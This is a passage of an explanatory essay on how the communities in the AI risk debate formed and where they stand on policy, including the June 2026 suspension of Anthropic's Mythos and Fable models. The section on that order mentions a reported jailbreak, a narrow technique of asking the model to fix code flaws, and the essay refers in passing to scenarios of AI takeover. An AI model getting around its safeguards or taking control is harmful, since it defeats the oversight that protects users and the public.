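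Some of the evidence for the theory comes from two studies by Kahan and colleagues. In 2012 they reported in Nature Climate Change on a survey of about 1,500 American adults. Egalitarian communitarians were more worried about climate change than hierarchical individualists, and the gap was widest among the people in each group with the most scientific knowledge and the best number skills. We would expect the opposite if people disagreed because some of them didn't understand the science. In an earlier experiment, reading the same balanced information about nanotechnology, which most participants knew little about, pushed people with different outlooks further apart.

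The main objection is that the effect is usually small. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in the 1990s that worldviews of this kind explain only about 5 to 10 per cent of the variation in how people perceive risks. The little evidence on AI fits that estimate. In Travis M.'s survey, conservatism explains about 5 per cent of the variation in worry about inequality (the correlation is −0.22, and 0.22² ≈ 0.05). This is a rough test, because politics isn't quite the same as Kahan's two scales.

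A better test would vary the remedy. Kahan and colleagues gave people in the United States and England a study about climate change to judge. Some had first read about the need for stricter limits on emissions, and others about geoengineering, which would use technology to counteract warming. Those who read about geoengineering were less divided over whether the study was sound. Researchers could show people the same test results for a dangerous AI model and tell half that the results support licensing, and the other half that the results support free security software for everyone. If the remedy changed how egalitarians and individualists judged the results, the theory would have passed a fairly hard test. Even then, people's motives for believing in a danger wouldn't show whether the danger is real.

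### Nineteen days in June

In June 2026, people with different fears about AI faced the same decision. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards against misuse. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably determine users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

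Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department hadn't published its legal basis, but it had probably relied on its power to require an export licence immediately by sending a company a letter. It had done this before to block sales of advanced chips to China. The power covers technology that someone sends abroad or shows to a foreigner, and it isn't clear that typing questions into a model on an American server counts as either.

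The two sides also disagreed about the facts. According to Rozenshtein, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards), and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that amounts to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It says that the flaws the model found were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

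If Anthropic was right, even someone who wants to keep dangerous AI from criminals had little reason to support the order. Restricting one model achieves almost nothing if an unrestricted one can do the same work, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict the others. If Sacks was right, the security view gave a good reason to act quickly. Either way, the order did little about misalignment, because it limited who could use the models but didn't stop anyone from training a more powerful one.

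Some critics of the order wanted government control of dangerous models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that the order resembled what many AI safety advocates had long wanted, but calls it "the worst version" of a licensing system because it was arbitrary and came after the release. Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, but it warned that the standard behind the order would essentially halt all new releases by the leading companies. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably not object to such a halt, though they would want training to stop as well.

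Others objected to the power itself. The digital rights group EFF saw the order as an escalation of earlier sanctions, which it considered retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic spying and fully autonomous weapons. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, the chief technology officer at Mozilla, argues that locking the models down only demonstrates who is in control. The AI research newsletter Interconnects reports that the open-source community saw the episode as a win, because businesses would want AI that no government could suddenly switch off.

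Distrusting AI companies didn't necessarily make people trust the order. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier calls Anthropic's original announcement of Mythos "obviously self-serving" but thinks a ban could gain only a short delay. Other leading models were at most a few months behind, and people were already getting similar results from cheaper models with better surrounding software. He writes that a delay would help if humanity used it to agree on what to do, but that no institution existed to reach such an agreement. He wanted publicly run AI and more funding for open-source models. According to the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf, who works there, had dismissed the Mythos announcement as "a marketing post". Anyone who agreed with her would have had little reason to think the order necessary.

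A better process would have answered some of these objections but not all of them. Suppose Congress had passed a law, independent testers had found that Fable could help criminals attack hospitals, and a court had reviewed the decision to withdraw it. Anthropic and Transformer would have lost their main complaint. AI Village, a hackers' group, probably would have too. It helped write an open letter against the order, but its *On Fable and Export Controls* accepts that countries have a right to regulate. Howard would still have objected, because the government and the company would both have kept a powerful model that the public couldn't use.

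Something close to that happened at the end of June. Reddie (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again, among them large American companies and government agencies. People who mainly feared criminals could welcome this as a sensible compromise, while those who mainly feared concentrated power could see it as the worst stage of the affair. The arrangement lasted only a few days. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* dates the removal of the restrictions on Fable to 30 June, and the model was back worldwide the next day.

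### Where the views stand on policy

The table compares where the views stand on four policies. "Probably" marks an inference from the rest of a view, and "unclear" means the view doesn't point either way. All other entries come from the writing of people who hold the view. Carlsmith has no row because his 2021 report leaves open what to do.

| View | Open weights | Licensing | International halt | State control of development |
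|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Probably against, for the most capable models | Probably too weak on its own | For | Probably against any state building superintelligence |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | For, with some caution | Against as a main strategy | Probably against | Probably against; want authority spread among regulators |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Probably against, for dangerous models | For tracking chips; probably for licensing models | Rely on deterrence instead | Expect rivals to sabotage a state's bid for superintelligence |
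| AI Now | Probably not enough to weaken big companies | For firm bans and outside inspection; probably wary of licences | Probably against one based on fear of extinction | For democratic control; probably wary of state ownership alone |
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | For sharing access among institutions; probably against full release | Probably for, if it also binds governments | Unclear | For limits on how leaders can use AI; probably against a single state project |
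| Howard | For | Against | Probably against | Probably against |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | Probably sympathetic, but doubtful that it would last | Probably no solution, since states may also stop needing people |

Many of these entries are inferences, so people who argue about what the other side wants are often guessing too. The documented entries don't correspond neatly to the three dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, agree with Howard about open models and licences, although he is writing about a much more powerful technology than they expect.

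Licensing may be arriving whether or not these writers want it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the government's framework for the most advanced models as "voluntary" in name only. The government reportedly completed the framework in August but declined to publish it. Unpublished rules may fail to stop a dangerous model, which one camp dislikes, and still give officials power over companies with no outside check, which another dislikes.

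People who distrust companies equally still disagree about state control. Bernie Sanders has announced a plan to put half of the largest AI firms into public ownership. In Jacobin (2026), Ben Burgis and Dustin Guastella praise the plan and want to nationalise the firms. Cecilia Rikap replies there that owning a company isn't the same as controlling it and that an American scheme would be a "nationalist trap". Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially.

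Sanders also takes extinction seriously. In April he hosted an online forum on AI as an existential threat. MIRI reports that he called there for countries to cooperate as they had on nuclear weapons. He can consistently want both public ownership and a treaty, but only if he trusts governments with a lot of power. EFF's account of the dispute with the Pentagon is a reason to be cautious about that trust. Anthropic could refuse to let the military use its models to spy on Americans because it was a private company. If the government had owned it, the officials who wanted the surveillance might also have decided whether to allow it.

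## How the communities formed, and who has changed their mind

Sanders's support for both public ownership and a treaty to prevent extinction looks unusual partly because the people who developed those two ideas seldom met. The communities in the AI debate have separate histories, which help explain what each accepts as evidence and whom it trusts.

### From a mailing list to a funded field

The misalignment-first community began among people who could hardly wait for superintelligence. In the 1990s a mailing list called the Extropians brought together transhumanists, who want technology to free people from limits such as ageing and death. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined as a teenager around 1995. Justen also counts Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, among the list's important names. In about 1998 Yudkowsky declared that "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" was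 the meaning of life until further notice. (The Singularity is the point at which technology, probably self-improving AI, changes the world faster than people can follow.)

Yudkowsky then tried to find a way to make such an AI benevolent. He published a plan in 2001 but never found an answer that satisfied him. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a forum about clear thinking whose members took AGI seriously long before most universities did. The same circle also helped start the race to build AGI, which it later came to fear. At a party after a conference in 2010, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major investment within weeks.

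Effective altruism started elsewhere, among philosophers in Oxford. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, was unconvinced about AI risk at first, and Holden Karnofsky, one of its co-founders, wrote a harsh criticism of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. By 2016 Open Philanthropy had made AI risk an official focus, and Justen puts its spending on the subject since then at more than $530 million. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

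There is less reason to suspect that AI safety researchers believe what their main donor believes now that more of the field's money comes from elsewhere. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up programmes, and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups.

### Two professions that learned opposite lessons

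People who worry about misuse mostly came from older professions, such as computer security. In 1988 a student's experimental program spread out of control and disabled perhaps a tenth of the internet, and the US government responded by funding a centre to coordinate defences. Security researchers then argued for years over whether to publish the flaws they found. Many settled on telling the software's maker first and publishing after a deadline. This works because the maker can send a repair to millions of machines.

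Biologists can't patch human bodies the way programmers patch software. In 1975, at a meeting in Asilomar, California, they agreed to limit their own genetic engineering experiments. In 2011 two teams modified a deadly bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, and a US advisory board asked journals to leave out the methods, though it later relented. Someone trained in computer security has therefore seen openness work, while someone trained in biosecurity has seen colleagues consider secrecy for good reasons. Their disagreement about open-weight models may come as much from their experience in those fields as from their views on AI.

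These professions had early contact with the misalignment-first community. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, brought security specialists together with researchers on existential risk. Open Philanthropy also funded biosecurity work. This shared funder may help explain why some people fear both AI takeover and engineered plagues, as may a shared concern for future generations.

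### A field that began with measurements

Research on algorithmic fairness grew out of measurable failures. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to predict who would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. Its maker disputed the analysis. Two years later Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst one misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

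The researchers soon had their own conference, now called FAccT, and institutes such as AI Now. Their field began by measuring present harm, so it makes sense that they prefer evidence of it. People who start from superintelligence have nothing yet to measure. Each group's approach may still work poorly for the other's subject.

### How a community passes on its beliefs

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) calls AI safety an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It describes a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and follows online debates about how to do the most good. The student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. The student meets the forecasts,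 moral views and career advice all at once and from the same people, much as Converse thought most people acquire their packages of belief. This can happen without anyone deceiving the student or offering a bad argument.

Ahmed and colleagues examine four parts of this culture: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business until the business went bankrupt in 2022, ran one such competition. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, the fund estimated a 15 per cent chance that, if people developed AGI by 2070, losing control of it would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future. It offered $500,000 for any analysis that lowered this estimate to 7 per cent or raised it to 35 per cent.

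A prize like this can entrench a community's assumptions, since entrants have to persuade judges who already hold them. It also pays people to convince the judges that those assumptions are wrong, which few movements have done. Which effect is stronger depends on who enters and wins.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's problems by building their own intellectual world, but may have lost some of its strengths. But universities can be insular too. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately exclude other communities, so their study can't show whether AI safety depends more on its forums and funders than AI ethics does on its conferences and institutes.

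### Seven ideologies in one word

In April 2024 First Monday, the journal that published Ahmed and colleagues' study, also published a more hostile history by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, summarises their claim that the drive to build AGI is rooted in the twentieth-century British and American eugenics movement. It adds that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI.

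Torres had already explained, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, why the seven ideologies belong together. Each grew out of earlier ones, and the same people shaped several of them. The ideologies share a vision of advanced technology bringing abundance, immortality and trillions of descendants in space. Part of the link to eugenics is Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

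The overlap in people is real, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom fit most of the seven labels. But Torres defines a "TESCREAList" in two ways, first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies. The difference is large. Suppose 10 per cent of people in some profession are linked to each ideology, and the links are completely independent. The chance that a person has at least two is

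1 − 0.9^7 − 7 × 0.1 × 0.9^6 ≈ 15 per cent,

but the chance of at least four is only about 0.3 per cent. So by the looser definition, about one person in seven would belong to the bundle even if there were no bundle at all.

The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, concedes that the concept can help outsiders see what a debate takes for granted. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else and that intelligent life should spread through space, much as Republicans and Democrats both accept elections. Brennan objects that Torres treats shared assumptions as shared beliefs. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

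Torres acknowledges that the bundle contains both "doomers" and "accelerationists". That makes it a poor guide to priorities, because we can't even infer from membership whether someone wants AI development to stop.

Brennan also argues that Torres and longtermists really disagree about facts. If AI might drive us extinct within 30 years, it deserves more worry than climate change, and otherwise it doesn't: "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it." This is right for people who think the risk is high, but at lower odds, as with Hana's choice between takeover and a plague, giving weight to future generations can change the answer.

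### Why a bad origin doesn't make a belief false

Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", and his follower Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation. Researchers now use those statistics to show that algorithms discriminate against black people, and the method's origin doesn't make their results false. Whether a belief is true usually doesn't depend on the history of the people who hold it. Misaligned AI is just as likely to kill everyone whether or not the first people to warn of it had repellent views about intelligence.

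Critics can also use the argument from origins against the people who make it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces Gebru and Torres's own rhetoric to theological debates of the early and middle twentieth century about whether history is heading for paradise. That history may be accurate, but it doesn't show that AI companies treat people fairly.

An idea's origin matters when someone cites widespread agreement as evidence, because people who learned a belief from the same forum didn't reach it independently. Critics can also use the origin to decide where to look for oversights. A movement whose founders cared mainly about intelligence might overlook dangers that intelligence does little to cause or fix, but critics would still have to find the actual oversight.

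Bristow and colleagues suggest separating a concept from particular conceptions of it, a distinction they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Nearly everybody can accept the concept of AI safety, and people can reject one conception of it, in which safe AGI takes humanity to the stars, while still wanting tests for deception. Bristow and colleagues also note that the critics of TESCREAL recognise uncertainty about how far AI developers endorse its ideologies.

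### Who writes papers with whom

On the simplest definition, AI safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include most work on fairness. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that researchers and organisations often talk in ways that conflict with this definition. So the border between "safety" and "ethics" may be partly social, and one way to find it is to look at who works together.

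In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how often AI safety and ethics researchers collaborate. They took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords, then a language model, to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. They classed authors as pure safety if their papers contained only safety keywords, pure ethics if their papers contained only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one community.

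That figure leaves out a lot of people. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' are within their own community. These two figures produce an overall 83.1 per cent only if every link to a mixed author is ignored, and mixed authors, who aren't clearly on either side, make up 51 per cent of the network. When two authors who are each clearly on one side write together, they come from the same community 83 per cent of the time. Chance alone would give about 51 per cent with the numbers of authors in the study, so the divide is real.

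The abstract also says that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the communities, but the detailed results are about authors, not papers. The 5 per cent of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of collaborators linking a safety author to an ethics author. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. In almost any scientific field, a few people with many co-authors connect the rest, so the 88.1 per cent figure is weak evidence of a split.

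| Pair of authors | Share connected by a chain of at most five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 23.6% |
| Two ethics authors | 15.0% |
| One of each | 16.9% |

If the labels were assigned at random, 21.5 per cent of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author would be connected, so the two groups are further apart than chance would predict. Still, an ethics author is slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety author than to another given ethics author. Some of the apparent distance between the camps comes from people in AI ethics working in small, scattered groups.

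Co-authorship shows who spends months working together, which is one way beliefs can spread, but not what anyone believes. Two people may write a paper on interpreting models while disagreeing about extinction, and two people who agree may never meet because they work in different professions and countries. The keywords also identify subjects rather than opinions. The safety list includes "AI misuse", while the ethics list includes surveillance and "power asymmetry", so the study can't separate misalignment-first researchers from misuse-first ones. Conference proceedings also leave out much of the argument about strategy, which takes place in essays and forum posts.

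### Did anyone reach these beliefs alone?

The fear of losing control to machines may well pass the test of independent discovery, because it is much older than the Extropians. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned in 1960 that as machines grew more capable, the catastrophe of their dominance "comes nearer and nearer" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*). In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person designs still cleverer ones.

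Turing, Wiener and Good did not reach this idea independently, however. Good had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, and Wiener had discussed ideas with Turing in England in 1947. Turing and Wiener both referred to Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a people who destroyed their machines for fear of being ruled by them. It is more accurate to say that the three scientists took Butler's idea seriously.

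None of the three held today's misalignment-first set of beliefs. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In autobiographical notes from 1998, he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". Yudkowsky soon also went from welcoming an intelligence explosion to fearing it. Good changed his mind in his eighties, before LessWrong existed, so his case is better evidence of independent discovery than the warnings usually quoted.

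Wiener feared misuse, concentration of power and, later, loss of control, a combination that is rare even now. No community yet existed to tell him which should come first. In 1947 he publicly refused to share his work on guided missiles because he feared how the military would use it. In 1949 he warned a trade union leader that automatic factories would put people out of work. The following year he wrote that the real danger from machines might be that a small group would use them to control everyone else.

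### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI. In May 2023 Hinton left Google so he could speak freely about the danger. He had thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. One of his reasons was that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it at once, which human brains can't do. Bengio also began warning of catastrophe that year. He has written that he had known the arguments for some time but hadn't taken them seriously enough, partly because it is unpleasant to think one's own work may be harmful.

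Hinton and Bengio had both heard the argument before, so they didn't discover it independently. But they had established careers outside the community that made it, and they changed their minds when language models improved. Their change of mind is better evidence for the argument than the agreement of a student who learned everything from one forum. It isn't conclusive, because the two have been colleagues for decades, and LeCun saw the same models and still thinks the fears are overblown.

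Hinton and Bengio also didn't adopt a ready-made set of priorities. Their worry about misalignment doesn't seem to have displaced their other concerns. Hinton has warned about dictators using AI and about its profits going to the rich, and Bengio has written about concentrated power as a threat to democracy.

### Dropping one belief and keeping the rest

Yudkowsky changed only some of his beliefs. Between 1998 and his later calls to shut down AI development, he continued to believe that superintelligence was possible and would matter more than anything else. But he changed his mind about whether it would be friendly, and he reversed his policy. This suggests that his policy depended on his beliefs about alignment, as we would expect from the misalignment argument.

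Karnofsky's case is harder to interpret. When he explained in 2016 how his views had changed, he listed both the importance of AI risk and his opinion of the effective altruism community. The arguments may have convinced him and raised his opinion of the people making them, or his respect for the people may have led him to give the arguments more credit, and he probably couldn't separate the two himself.

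Torres, by contrast, was a longtermist philosopher before concluding that the ideology was deeply harmful, according to Brennan. Torres still expects advanced technology to cause a global catastrophe if development continues at the current rate, and supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. So someone can abandon longtermism, and even become one of its fiercest critics, and still want to stop AI. This fits the earlier conclusion that the case against extinction doesn't depend on future generations.

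### Three forecasts in November 2026

Amid the rapid progress of 2026, the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, publicly changed its forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Previously, even the author who expected this soonest gave only even odds of it happening before 2029. The main evidence for the new forecast was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research.

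Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its speed in mathematics.

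The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil may also have moved to earlier dates, having said on Patel's podcast in April 2025 that AI might fully replace a remote worker around 2045, which sounds like an easier milestone than full automation.

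If forecasts hold a bundle together, people who changed their forecasts should also have changed their views about alignment, power and policy. Some of those changes would be justified, since having less time to prepare is a reason to worry more about both misalignment and concentration, and to want action sooner. But an AI's ability to prove theorems quickly isn't evidence about whether its aims are hidden or its owners are honest. Anyone who changed their mind about those questions in the same month without further evidence was probably adopting their friends' views.

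The AI Futures Project has the longest record. In late 2025 its best-known forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, pushed his forecast back to around 2030, and a year later the project moved its dates earlier again. Its priorities stayed much the same throughout. It continued to treat alignment as a central problem, and it was also concerned from the start about power in a few hands, since *AI 2027* has one ending in which AI takes over and another in which a small committee controls the AI that wins.

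Two weeks after announcing a shorter forecast, Patel was asking guests what people should do next, so the change seems to have raised the question of policy without settling it. A researcher would need Patel's estimates of the risk of failed alignment and of a seizure of power, from before and after the change, to tell whether more than the forecast changed.

Erdil is the clearest example of someone who expects very capable AI but worries little about misalignment. Erdil's forecast that machines will do all human work by about 2040 is radical by almost any standard, and far from Narayanan and Kapoor's. But Erdil was one of the three critics who faulted Yudkowsky and Soares for offering too little evidence, and in 2025 co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Since Erdil doesn't expect AI to stay weak, this relaxed attitude to misalignment probably comes from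 a different view of what counts as good evidence about AI's aims.

### A ban that people support for different reasons

Many people besides Wiener, Hinton and Bengio combine parts of several bundles. Derek Thompson, for instance, accepts the normal-technology account of jobs but not its account of safety. Bristow and colleagues call someone who publicly agrees with the other side a "surprising validator", and think such people help opposing groups understand each other.

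The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that people can develop it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former Democratic national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry.

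These people could hardly have reached the same policy from one shared worldview, and they didn't need to. The statement's short preamble lists several concerns, including people becoming economically obsolete, losses of freedom and dignity, threats to national security, and extinction, and a signer needed to accept only one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of result an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a decision without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it. Courts and parliaments routinely rely on such agreements.

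Agreement on the ban is therefore weak evidence of agreement about the danger. Bannon may not accept Hinton's account of how digital minds learn, and Hinton may not share the religious and family concerns that Justen finds among Trump's populist supporters, though the signatures may still be sincere. When people want the same thing for unrelated reasons, it is more likely that at least one reason is sound than if they all relied on a single argument. But we can't tell from the number of signatures which reason that is.

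The signers would disagree about lifting the ban if only one of its two conditions were met. Suppose scientists agreed that they could control a superintelligence, but most of the public still didn't want one. A person who had signed only because of misalignment would have no reason left to object, while someone who had signed because a few companies were making a decision that belongs to everybody would object as strongly as before. If instead the public wanted superintelligence and the scientists were still worried, the first person would still object and the second would not.

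A similar coalition has already met this difficulty in the United States. Justen reports that after the Senate vote in July 2025, allies of the technology industry tried again in November to block state AI laws, this time through a defence bill. The left–right alliance held, and more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters opposing the attempt. In December Trump bypassed Congress with an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The industry's opponents had agreed on which bill to stop, but replacing the order with a national law would require them to agree on what the law should prevent and who should enforce it. The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't name an enforcer either, and many of its signers would probably be reluctant to give that power to one another's governments.
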